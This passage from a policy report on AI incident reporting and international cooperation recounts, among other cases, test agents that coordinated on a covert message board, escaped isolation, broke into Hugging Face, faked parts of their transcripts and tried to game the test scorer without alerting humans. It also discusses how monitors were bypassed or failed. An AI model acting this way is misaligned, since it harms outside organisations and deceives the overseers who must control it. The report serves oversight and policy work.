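New York's law keeps the report secret from the public but allows its use in court. The other rule makes an anonymised version public, which the attorney general cannot use as evidence. That rule is more useful to a rival developer, which could read the public version and prevent the next incident.

Neither rule expressly stops the hospital from using the report. The aviation regulation restricts only the FAA, and the ASRS makes private lawsuits harder mainly by destroying the original reports. To keep the report out of the hospital's case, lawmakers would have to protect it from discovery, as the physicians in the survey wanted. Even then, the hospital could demand the developer's logs and question the engineers who switched off the filter.

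### Whether immunity forgives negligence

Opponents of immunity argue that a careless company could escape punishment by filing a report and that victims might never learn what happened. An aviation case supports part of this objection. In January 2006 a mechanic in El Paso, Texas, died while looking for an oil leak on an engine that two pilots were running. Within 24 hours the pilots asked for the accident to be handled under the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), in which employees report to their airline and a committee from the airline, the union and the FAA decides what to do.

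The committee, whose FAA member had previously flown for the same airline, accepted the request. The pilots received letters of warning, although an FAA inspector believed they had intentionally disregarded safety. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action Program* (2009) concluded that some committees treated ASAP as an amnesty. It recommended excluding accidents from ASAP, as the ASRS does.

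The case is weaker evidence that immunity hides facts, because the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board both investigated the death, and FAA investigators recommended a $55,000 penalty against the airline. But ASAP's confidentiality was so strict that the auditors couldn't check whether committees had accepted other accidents. Any AI reporting system should let an independent auditor see the original reports.

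Pilots may leave a reporting programme if its protection seems too weak. According to the audit, pilots at American Airlines, Comair and US Airways left in disputes over action against colleagues who had reported. Many pilots regarded even extra training as punishment.

Defenders of immunity rely partly on exclusions for reckless or deliberate conduct. These exclusions work reasonably well for a pilot who misreads an instrument, but they are harder to apply to a company. A developer that tests agents on the open internet chooses that setting deliberately, even if it doesn't intend the break-in that follows. The ASAP committees had similar trouble because the FAA had never properly defined "intentional disregard for safety". An AI law would need to specify whether knowingly leaving a safeguard off counts as recklessness. It probably should count, since otherwise a company could save money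 on safety and then report the results as accidents.

Lawmakers can also withdraw protection from late reports. The ASRS's 10-day deadline runs from when a person noticed the violation or should have noticed it, so carelessness doesn't extend it. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about a false tip its model had sent within about two weeks of detecting it, but more than two months after it was sent. Under the aviation rule, the company might well have lost its immunity. Requiring a clean five-year record would also limit repeated forgiveness, but it could exclude a large developer after one violation, when regulators still need its reports.

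The best reply is that a law can protect the report without protecting the underlying facts. In aviation, victims and regulators lose little from this protection, because radar, other crews and investigators provide independent evidence. People harmed by an AI agent may have no evidence other than the company's confidential report, which they wouldn't see, and may not even know that an agent was involved.

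Unlimited liability doesn't guarantee that victims will find out what happened either. Wei and Heim note that manufacturers have used confidential settlements and broad court orders to keep product defects secret. A sensible compromise would require the developer to send victims a plain notice of what its agent did, with dates and logs that they could use in court. The law would protect only the separate analysis of why it happened and how to prevent it. The developer would still have to pay for the damage, but explaining the cause candidly would no longer increase the amount it owes.

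## Investigating incidents and passing on the lessons

Preventing another incident takes more than a candid analysis. Someone first has to preserve the evidence, which routine maintenance or the agents themselves can erase within days. An investigator then has to establish the cause, tell the people who can act on it, and check later whether they did. In early July 2026, OpenAI investigated misbehaving agents, fixed the flaw it found and restarted its tests, but within a week its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

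### The warnings before the attack

On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report on the attack, which traces the agents' behaviour back to May:

| Date | What OpenAI's staff could see | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents use an improvised message board and reach the internet without permission | Training and testing continue |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags agents scanning the research network, and staff trace this to a hacking test | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
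| 4–5 July | Agents overload an internal service, and staff find that they had taken control of it | OpenAI takes the service offline, revokes the agents' credentials and closes the flaw |
| 7 July | The service is running again on a new installation | Hacking tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Nothing that staff connect with Hugging Face | Tests continue while agents break into Hugging Face |

Staff did several things well in the investigation of 5 July. They preserved the storage of the compromised service and told the software's maker about the flaw the next day. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise that agents were coordinating through a message board, or why that mattered. They treated the problem as faulty software. By 8 July, agents had built a new board using a different method.

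OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed and failed to act on several of them. The attack would likely not have happened that week if OpenAI had paused its hacking tests until somebody could explain the message board, though this is only an inference.

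OpenAI also took some time to discover that it was the attacker. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 19 July, an alert about different activity led OpenAI's staff to files that agents had stored on an outside service. The files contained Hugging Face credentials. When OpenAI passed these on, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in, and that its investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server.

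### What the outside investigators saw

OpenAI then invited METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, to study how the agents had behaved. Their joint report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices instead of the planned two. The investigators took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. They also spoke in some depth with nine researchers.

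The extra visits changed the findings considerably. A transcript here is the record of one agent's reasoning and actions:

| Visit | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 280 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and the contents of the main message board, which arrived late on the last day | No confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same material, with more time | Signs that most of the relevant activity was missing; OpenAI later estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% |
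| 15–16 August | 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set, chosen by a simple search | Over 90% of the activity on the board, and the discovery that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts |

If the investigators had gone home after two days, they would have missed the falsified records.

About 1,200 agents, each meant to work alone, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board between 8 and 13 July. Roughly 700 joined the attack, and they coordinated their actions. One agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods, some agents recruited others for risky experiments, and some announced plans that others could veto. At least 19 posted cryptographic keys so that others could check who had sent a message. The coordination often failed, for instance when one agent gave others only 40 seconds to object. No agent tried to alert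 a human, and the investigators found at most six that considered it.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents cared more about learning how the scorer, the program that marks the test, worked than about finding answers to the test. In an early account that drew on Hugging Face's own analysis, Fortune (2026) had reported that the agents were looking for answers. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. Many had concluded that their tasks were impossible and wanted to make a cheat look like an honest solution. They expected the scorer to check how they had got the answer, but OpenAI had not implemented such a check.

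The findings suggest that the problem lies in the test itself, whose developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be attacked in the intended way. If the agents had mainly been trying to get the answers, OpenAI could have concentrated on hiding them better. Another company could apply the findings without knowing anything secret about OpenAI's models, by removing impossible tasks or giving agents a way to report them.

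### What they could not examine

OpenAI set the investigation period at 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from the last week of that period. The period excluded the message boards from May and the agents' takeover of parts of OpenAI's infrastructure up to 19 July. The agreement also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its response and its planned repairs. The investigators could not run the internal model that accounted for about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had blocked access to it after the incident.

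The most serious omission was an explanation of how training had produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR had argued shortly before that this should be one of the central questions in any such investigation. OpenAI's report states that agents were trained during the weeks when the unintended message board and internet access existed, so training may have rewarded agents for using them. Only somebody with access to the training records could test this hypothesis.

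OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they say so, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. An investigator whom the company could not refuse would not have to worry about being invited back.

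### Keeping evidence that agents cannot alter

The transcripts gave the start and end of each run but not the time of each action. The investigators had to estimate those times from clues, such as an agent checking the clock. In their main test, the median error was 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. An error that large could change the outcome of a dispute over whether a developer could have stopped an attack. Recording the time of every action would avoid the problem.

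Falsification is harder to deal with. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained actions or results that an agent had faked. The fakes that were found were small, obvious experiments, but a successful forgery would be hard to find. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained enough control over the system to edit it. Wijk and colleagues think significant changes are unlikely but cannot rule them out. A log is much better evidence if the system that writes it immediately sends a copy to a machine no agent can reach.

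Even complete records can be hard to analyze. The three investigators had more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they had AI agents do most of the reading. The AI agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They made errors that the investigators noticed only later, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents in the transcripts. The investigators could not rule out that the AI agents had deliberately deceived them. Repeating a sample of the analysis with another developer's model would be a sensible check, provided that OpenAI allowed a competitor's model to process the transcripts.

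NIST Internal Report 8621, published in November 2026, summarises a workshop held on 14 May, before the summer's incidents. According to MeriTalk, participants stressed that responders need access to useful evidence and clear responsibilities across suppliers. They also identified a conflict between keeping prompts, outputs and records of tool use for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them. For example, the log of an agent that copied patients' records may contain those records, so deleting it would protect the patients' privacy but destroy the proof of what the agent took. A developer could instead encrypt such logs, restrict who may open them and set a date for deletion.

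NIST plans to examine how logging should change, which could lead to new guidance on events in a model's life cycle, the origin of data and forensic evidence. It also intends to update its general guide, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* by Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025). None of this work has a deadline, so for now developers that run large tests have to decide for themselves which records to keep.

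### Why similar incidents kept happening

Anthropic's models had entered real organisations' systems before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but the public learned of this only after that attack. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations in misconfigured tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic may not have noticed the breaches for part of that time. Google and Meta were also among the companies that disclosed unauthorised actions by agents between July and October.

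Similar failures are as compatible with several contractors making the same mistake as with a single shared contractor. A shared contractor is possible because test companies often work for several developers, and Anthropic attributed its PyPI incident to a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* relays OpenAI's statement that incidents involving UK AISI and Irregular, an AI security company, were separate from the Hugging Face attack, but incidents that are separate in that sense can still share a weakness.

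If one contractor set up several of the tests, it could have warned every client after the first failure, unless its contracts prevented it. If there were several contractors, the warning would have had to come from a developer, a government or an industry body. In either case, the warning only needed to tell testers to check from inside the test machine whether it could reach the public internet. That check takes minutes and reveals nothing about anyone's model.

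Whether an earlier warning would have worked depends on the failure. A notice from Anthropic in May might have prevented later tests from running on machines that were online by mistake. It probably would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had tried to isolate its machines and the agents got around the controls. The disclosure on 30 July came too late to prevent any earlier cases at Google or Meta.

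Some evidence also suggests that publicity alone is too weak. OpenAI announced its agents' role on 21 July. Four days later, agents in a UK AISI test with open internet access began to target real people and organisations. That left little time to respond, and OpenAI's detailed report was still five weeks away. But a warning that named one faulty assumption, with a request for every recipient to confirm they had checked it, would have had a better chance of preventing this than a news story.

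### How air accidents and cyberattacks are investigated

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air accidents in the United States, determines their probable cause and recommends changes. It has been fully independent of the Department of Transportation since 1975, and it cannot fine an airline or withdraw a pilot's licence. Federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, although a court can still hear the underlying facts. The manufacturer and the airline supply engineers to help investigate, but the board alone decides on the cause.

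The recommendations are public and addressed to named recipients. The board cannot force anyone to accept them, but the Department of Transportation must respond within 90 days to those it receives, and the board publishes whether each recipient has complied. Full investigations often take a year or more, which would be very slow for AI, where developers replace their best models within months. But the board can issue urgent recommendations before an investigation ends, and an AI investigator would need to do this routinely.

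The Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) tried to bring this approach to computer security. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and it brought together officials and industry experts under the Department of Homeland Security. It published three reviews, which covered a flaw in the widely used software Log4j, the hacking group Lapsus$, and a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service. In the last, published in 2024, the board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the board's members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies.

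| | NTSB | CSRB | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts an investigation | The board, under a legal duty | The president or the homeland security secretary | OpenAI, by invitation |
| How it gets evidence | Can issue subpoenas | Voluntary cooperation | Requests to OpenAI |
| Who controls the published text | The board | The board | The investigators, subject to OpenAI's redactions |
| Who checks the repairs | The board tracks every recommendation | No power to enforce them | Outside the agreement |

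The Microsoft review is good evidence that a board without subpoena power can still criticise a powerful company. The CSRB's end shows why such a board also needs independence from the president. One president had created it by executive order, so the next could remove all its members without asking Congress. An AI board set up in the same way would be just as vulnerable, especially if it had just criticised a company that the government depends on.

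### GovAI's seven recommendations

In September 2026, GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* used the Hugging Face case to argue that existing rules do not reliably lead to investigations or spread the lessons from them. California had judged the attack not reportable. OpenAI did notify the EU, but the EU does not require an outside investigation. The right-hand column below applies each of the paper's recommendations to the case.

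| GovAI recommends | Likely effect in the Hugging Face case |
|---|---|
| Mandatory reports of near misses | The June alert might have reached an authority before the attack |
| Coverage of training, evaluation and internal use | The rules would clearly cover the main model, which OpenAI never meant to release |
| Independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | Investigators could have examined training and OpenAI's response |
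| More reliable identification of agents | Hugging Face might have known sooner whose agents they were |
| Rules on which data developers must preserve | Transcripts could have included the time of each action |
| Trial safe harbours for early, candid reports | OpenAI's lawyers might have had less reason for caution |
| Plans to fix failures, checks on those plans, and sharing across the industry | Outsiders could know whether the promised repairs work |

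Most of these would require little more from a developer than storage and staff time. The compulsory investigation is harder, because it would give outsiders access to a company's most secret systems without its consent.

Cost is the weakest objection. If the threshold for investigation selected three large cases a year, computing would cost about $1.2 million, at $400,000 per case, plus salaries. At that rate, investigating all of the roughly 15 cases that reached an outside party between July and October would have cost $6 million, more than half of CAISI's annual budget, but few of them involved hundreds of agents, and investigators could read the transcript of a single stray agent in a day or two. Charging the developer would be reasonable, since its agents caused the incident, as long as the payment went through a public body and the developer could not choose the investigator.

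**Secrecy** is a more serious problem, because the most important thing to find out, how training produced the behaviour, is also what rivals would most like to know. OpenAI withheld details of how it had trained and used its internal model. An investigator with compulsory powers could see them under a duty of confidentiality and write two reports, a full one for the government and a public one that explains the cause without giving training details that rivals could copy. The investigator should decide what to leave out after hearing the company's objections. This would not remove the risk of a leak.

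Expertise is probably the tightest limit on investigations. METR investigated OpenAI's agents in August, agreed to review UK AISI's incident, and in November took on part of the assessment of OpenAI's largest training run. The same few people are in demand as investigators and as paid or unpaid partners of the companies they might have to investigate. Borrowing engineers from the companies, as the NTSB does from manufacturers, would help, since OpenAI's own researchers explained much of the data to Wijk and colleagues. But the permanent staff would have to be good enough to notice when a borrowed engineer's explanation suited the employer. A new board could begin with one or two cases a year and train people on them. This would be slow, but better than having to investigate everything without qualified staff.

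Compulsory reviews could also reduce goodwill. OpenAI's staff were forthcoming with investigators they had invited, and the company twice offered more access than it had first agreed to. Staff questioned under subpoena might disclose only what the law required. It would therefore make sense to keep reviews voluntary for ordinary incidents and compel them only when outsiders suffered a serious intrusion or a developer refused to cooperate.

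### Checking that a repair works

OpenAI has promised tighter isolation, more monitoring of agents' reasoning and a clearer procedure for deciding when to stop a test. It claims its new monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check this claim.

An outsider could test the monitor by running it on the July transcripts and on a large set of harmless ones. The harmless transcripts are needed to measure false alarms, because a monitor that constantly raises alarms would also have caught the attack. If OpenAI starts 20,000 agents and the monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand, staff receive 20 false alarms. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity whenever they cannot dismiss an alarm within 30 minutes, but people who have dismissed 20 alarms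 in a row may dismiss the next one even if it is genuine. On 27 June, OpenAI's monitoring raised a genuine alarm, and the staff who investigated it let the test continue.

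## Exchange between governments

OpenAI could let an outsider test its new monitor, and the US government could perhaps require it to. Most other governments have no such power, because no frontier developer is headquartered in their country. In a commentary for Delo, Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin cite Stanford University's AI Index, which counted 59 notable models from American developers in 2025 and one from a British developer.

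A government whose country has no AI developer can test models after their release, read what others publish and examine the logs of its own hacked systems. But it can't examine a model before release, and it may not know that an AI agent caused a break-in until somebody abroad tells it, as happened to Australia. The European Union is less dependent on others because its AI Act covers companies that offer models in its market, wherever they are based. A small country could copy that rule, but a developer might stop selling there.

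*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) gives three reasons for governments that do host developers to share information. Foreign institutes that know the same methods can take on part of the work. If those institutes also expect similar things from companies, the companies face fewer conflicting demands and have less reason to move to a country with looser rules. Sharing may also make other governments more willing to cooperate later. The host can get useful information in return, since a foreign victim of an incident may have logs that the developer lacks.

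Thurnherr also warns that companies may volunteer less information if an institute passes it on too freely, and that a leak could help a rival state or a criminal. The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. If each government that receives a document has an independent 2% chance of leaking it (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak is 17% with nine recipients and 45% with thirty. This matters much more for a working jailbreak than for a test method that anyone may see.

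### The network of institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not among them. According to Thurnherr, participants promised to share research, results of domestic evaluations, ways of interpreting tests and technical tools "as appropriate", so each could decide what to withhold.

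In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British and American institutes had dropped "safety" from their names earlier that year. The network's new name describes a narrower purpose, the science of testing models. Governments with different policies can agree more easily on how to measure a model than on what to do about the results.

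The members have tried out their methods together in three exercises:

| Exercise | What the members tested | Main lesson |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on academic knowledge, invented facts and several languages | Small differences in method can change the results |
| February 2025 | Two open-weight models in ten languages, with over 6,000 newly translated prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks | Safeguards vary between languages, and so does the reliability of AI models that grade the answers |
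| Later in 2025 | Agents running on open and closed models, for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking | Testers first need to agree on how to run and score such tests |

The language exercise shows what countries without frontier developers can contribute. Kenyan testers can judge whether a model's refusal in Kiswahili makes sense, which an American laboratory might not check. Anyone can read the published lessons, so they are close to a pure public good.

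However, these exercises don't show that the members will share anything sensitive. The exercises concentrated on methods, and the first two used models whose weights anyone could download, so the members had little to lose by sharing the results.

### What institutes can safely tell each other

Thurnherr proposes a way to decide what the British and American institutes should share with the network. If sharing information would be useful, an institute would ask whether it is proprietary, so that sharing it could make companies trust the institute less, and whether a leak could advance capability research or endanger national security. If both answers are no, the institute would share the information by default. If either answer is yes, it would keep the information out of the network for now, though it could still tell a trusted ally. If the answers are unclear, it would decide case by case.

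| Thurnherr's advice | Examples |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Standards for evaluation and risk management, testing software such as Inspect, definitions of incidents, lessons about running an institute |
| Decide case by case | Detailed test methods, preliminary research, forecasts of capabilities, test results after a model's release |
| Keep out of the network | Test results before release, access to unreleased models, model weights, detailed reports of cyber incidents at developers |

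A finding can belong in a different row depending on how much detail is shared. Reporting that a model completed a simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts is much less sensitive than sharing the prompts and tools that got it to do so. Thurnherr expects that finer categories would settle many of the unclear cases.

The advice to withhold results until release protects developers but puts countries that host none at a disadvantage. A hospital in Norway would not learn that a new model is good at breaking into its software until attackers could use the model too. An institute could reduce this problem by telling foreign governments which software to update, and by when, without naming the model or giving its scores.

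Thurnherr worries that a detailed report of a cyber incident would reveal a developer's weaknesses and make it easier to steal a model. That is a good reason to protect reports of attacks on developers, but a much weaker reason for silence when a developer's agent has broken into somebody else's system. The victim's government can do a lot with just the date, the addresses involved and a list of the data the agent copied.

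Thurnherr also warns that too much sharing could produce a "monoculture" in which every institute relies on the same method and so makes the same mistakes. The network's first exercise supports this concern, because if small differences in method change the results, an institute that copies another's test exactly will reproduce its result without learning whether it is right.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

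The United States and China first discussed an emergency channel for AI in 2023. At talks in Switzerland the next year, the Chinese delegation treated American concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). That November the two countries did agree to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in further talks until Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments in spring 2026.

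In September 2026, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, both governments announced "a bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a separate dialogue on risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls AI "SI". Neither defines an incident or specifies who will answer at each end.

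Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* disagreed about what the channel would probably cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that one trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A breach like the one at Services Australia would clearly meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's.

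The channel would mainly help prevent an accident from being mistaken for an attack. Suppose an American company's AI agents escape from a test and enter a Chinese electricity company's network. Chinese officials would see an intrusion from American servers and have to guess whether the US government had ordered it. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Christopher LaRoche as writing that it is unclear how either government could now assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

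A telephone call alone wouldn't provide that assurance, since a government that had ordered an attack would also call it an accident. The caller would need to provide details that Chinese engineers could check against their own logs, such as the agents' addresses and the time the company shut them down. The call would also have to come quickly. OpenAI found out about its agents' attack on Hugging Face a week after it had ended, so a hotline in July would have been no use during the attack.

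The channel was apparently not yet working in November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports a speech in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the countries were still establishing it. He also expected them to exchange practices for testing models before release. Neither government has announced a warning sent through the channel.

Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The next day Trump told reporters that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not explain what these would be or when negotiations would start. Bessent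 said the presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

This progress is modest but may be worth having. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before they face an emergency. Other countries would also benefit if a call prevented a conflict. But the warnings would be a club good with two members, and a third country would have no right to be told if an agent had entered its systems.

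### The September declaration and the Singapore pilot

Governments outside those talks have tried to organise their own exchange. On 21 September 2026 Norway's prime minister and Finland's president launched a declaration, which 22 leaders had signed by that day. The declaration, published in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), asks companies for mandatory testing before release, and governments for common standards and "shared reporting of serious safety incidents". It also asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification.

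The declaration is not binding. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* reports that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories, though France joined later. Most of the governments that asked for shared reporting therefore had few incidents of their own to report, while the United States and China, which could report the most, had not signed.

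On 28 October Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, made a more practical proposal, a pilot for AI incident reporting, at an online meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety* reports that he wanted interested countries to start small and "test what works". They would first agree on categories of incidents and on the information to share, then work out how to collect and exchange it securely, and only later consider a wider framework.

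Wong pointed out that businesses and governments that use AI also encounter serious failures and near misses, which existing rules may not require anyone to report. Their reports would make the pilot less dependent on the US government. A bank in Singapore could report that an American company's agent had nearly made an unauthorised payment, and a Norwegian bank using the same agent could then stop it from making payments. The pilot still wouldn't cover near misses inside OpenAI or Anthropic unless those companies took part.

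| | US–China channel | Singapore pilot | September declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | Two governments | Any interested countries and other parties | 22 leaders at first, others later |
| Main purpose | Warn each other and avoid escalation | Learn from failures | Agree on standards and shared reporting |
| What it covers | "AI incidents", not yet defined | Incidents and near misses, in categories still to be agreed | Serious safety incidents |
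| Position in November 2026 | Being set up | Proposed, with no participants named | Signed, but not binding |

Twelve days after Wong's speech, nine governments and nine companies signed another declaration in Paris. The governments included France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and the companies included Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. They also recognise the value of sharing timely information about control incidents and other early signs of serious harm.

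The Paris text is more useful than the September one in one respect, because companies that hold the information signed it. But it only recognises the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", so the signatories had not yet decided to join or build anything like Wong's pilot. It also contains no deadline or penalty. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, says it lacks teeth. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

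### One event, several reports

Any exchange of this kind needs categories that mean the same thing in each country. The OECD published a common reporting framework in February 2025. Its 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, cover details such as what happened, who was harmed, the type and severity of the harm, and which AI system was involved. Countries can adopt the format and still decide for themselves which events companies must report.

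The OECD separates incidents from hazards by whether harm occurred, while the American definition of a control incident depends on whether an agent broke its operator's limits. If an agent enters a foreign network and damages nothing, the event is therefore a control incident under the American definition but may be only a hazard under the OECD's. Two governments using these different definitions would seem to disagree about how often agents misbehave if they exchanged only totals.

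As an example with invented numbers, suppose a developer must report one event to four authorities. Its staff need 40 hours to establish the facts. For each authority, its lawyers also need 10 hours to decide whether the event qualifies and 10 hours to write the report.

| Arrangement | Hours |
|---|---|
| Four definitions and four forms | 40 + 4 × 10 + 4 × 10 = 120 |
| Four definitions and one form | 40 + 4 × 10 + 10 = 90 |
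| One definition and one form | 40 + 10 + 10 = 60 |

A shared form saves a quarter of the work, and a shared definition saves another quarter. Governments are unlikely to agree on one legal definition soon, but they could save part of that second quarter by asking factual questions, such as whether the agent entered a system without permission or whether anyone was hurt. Each authority could then apply its own threshold to the same answers. Deadlines would still differ, so the shared form would have to be short enough to complete within New York's 72-hour deadline and allow later additions.

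Sixty hours of work is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size, but it falls in the first days after an incident, when the engineers who can explain the event are also trying to contain it. Authorities would benefit too, because they could recognise four reports of one event and count it once.

### Governments can pass on only what they know

A hotline or a common form is of little use to a government that doesn't learn of incidents at its own companies. Triolo told VOA that the United States and China would each first need a domestic system that requires major companies to report serious incidents. Lee and Hedlin make the same argument, noting that even the White House accord doesn't oblige its signatories to notify regulators. China's government has much more power over its companies, but it divides oversight among several agencies, some of which lack technical expertise. Many of the best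 Chinese experts work at private institutes that can't demand access to a company's models or internal logs.

How much governments can share with each other depends on domestic reporting. Suppose a developer notices 80% of its incidents and reports half of those to its government, which passes on half of the reports. Other countries then hear about 20% of incidents (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5). A hotline through which the government passed on every report would raise this to 40%. Making the developer report every incident it noticed would have the same effect, and doing both would raise the share to 80%. Nobody would hear about the remaining 20% unless the victims noticed them.

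Reporting laws can also restrict who officials may share incident reports with. California's law, for example, doesn't include foreign governments among the permitted recipients. Australia would have had to depend on the US federal government to pass the report on.

The United States may have a reason not to share a report with other governments. If the report describes a flaw in widely used software, an intelligence agency may want to keep the flaw secret so that it can use it against foreign targets, which would leave the software's maintainers and users exposed at home and abroad. Even a government that wants to warn its allies may fear that if it tells twenty of them, the information will reach attackers.

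Notice from the developer avoids part of this problem. OpenAI notified Australia directly, although late. A rule could require developers to notify the government of any country whose systems their agents have entered, with a copy to their own government. The notice would give the victim the information needed to find the damage. A description of the cause, without the dangerous details, could then go to every country through the institute network. The developer's own government might still ask for a delay if publishing a flaw would expose many others, but it should have to give an end date.

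### What the treaty after Chernobyl achieved

Norway's prime minister compared the institution he wanted for AI to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The IAEA already administers a treaty that requires governments to warn each other.

On 28 April 1986, two days after the explosion at Chernobyl, radiation alarms went off at a nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away. The Soviet Union acknowledged the accident only that evening. Five months later governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which works as follows:

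1. If an accident could cause a significant release of radiation across a border, the country where it happens must immediately notify the countries that may be affected, either directly or through the IAEA, as well as the IAEA itself.
2. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and then what it knows about the cause, the release, the weather and measurements of radiation.
3. The IAEA informs its members and other countries that may be affected.
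4. Each country names a contact point that is available at all times.

The nuclear treaty focuses on the information potential victims need. A country can warn its neighbours about a radioactive cloud without revealing how to build a reactor. An AI treaty could likewise require countries to report the date of an intrusion and the systems affected, but not the model's design. Nuclear regulators use a separate system to exchange lessons from smaller events, and mostly keep the detailed reports among themselves. AI could also have separate systems for warnings and lessons, but more of the lessons should be public because many of the people who need them run ordinary businesses.

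The nuclear treaty also has serious gaps. The country where an accident happens judges for itself whether the release is significant, reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary, and the treaty provides no penalty for failing to report. In autumn 2017 monitoring stations across much of Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that there had been an accident, and no government has accepted responsibility.

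Europe knew that something had happened because radiation sets off detectors wherever the wind carries it. An AI agent's intrusion can look like the work of an ordinary hacker, so a government that kept quiet about one would be less likely to be found out. The affected countries are also harder to identify, since an agent can reach a computer anywhere and its log may be the only record of where it went.

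An AI treaty would also have to settle which country must give the warning. If an American company runs an agent in a Norwegian data centre and the agent breaks into a Kenyan hospital, a rule based on location would make Norway responsible, though its government may know nothing about the agent. The duty should probably fall on the United States, because it has authority over the company that holds the log. If the agent instead runs privately on a downloaded open-weight model, there may be no company with a log, and Kenya would have to investigate with whatever the hospital had recorded.

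## Who pays and what makes participants contribute

Every arrangement so far depends on developers disclosing things they could keep to themselves. A developer that considers only its own interests will disclose a finding if hiding it would cost more on average:

qL ≥ d

Here d is again the cost of disclosing, q is the chance that someone discovers an omission, and L is what the developer then loses. In a club, L is the value of membership, and under a law it is the fine. Someone also has to pay for the tests, the auditors and the officials who read the reports, and whoever pays can often decide who sees the results.

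### Public money

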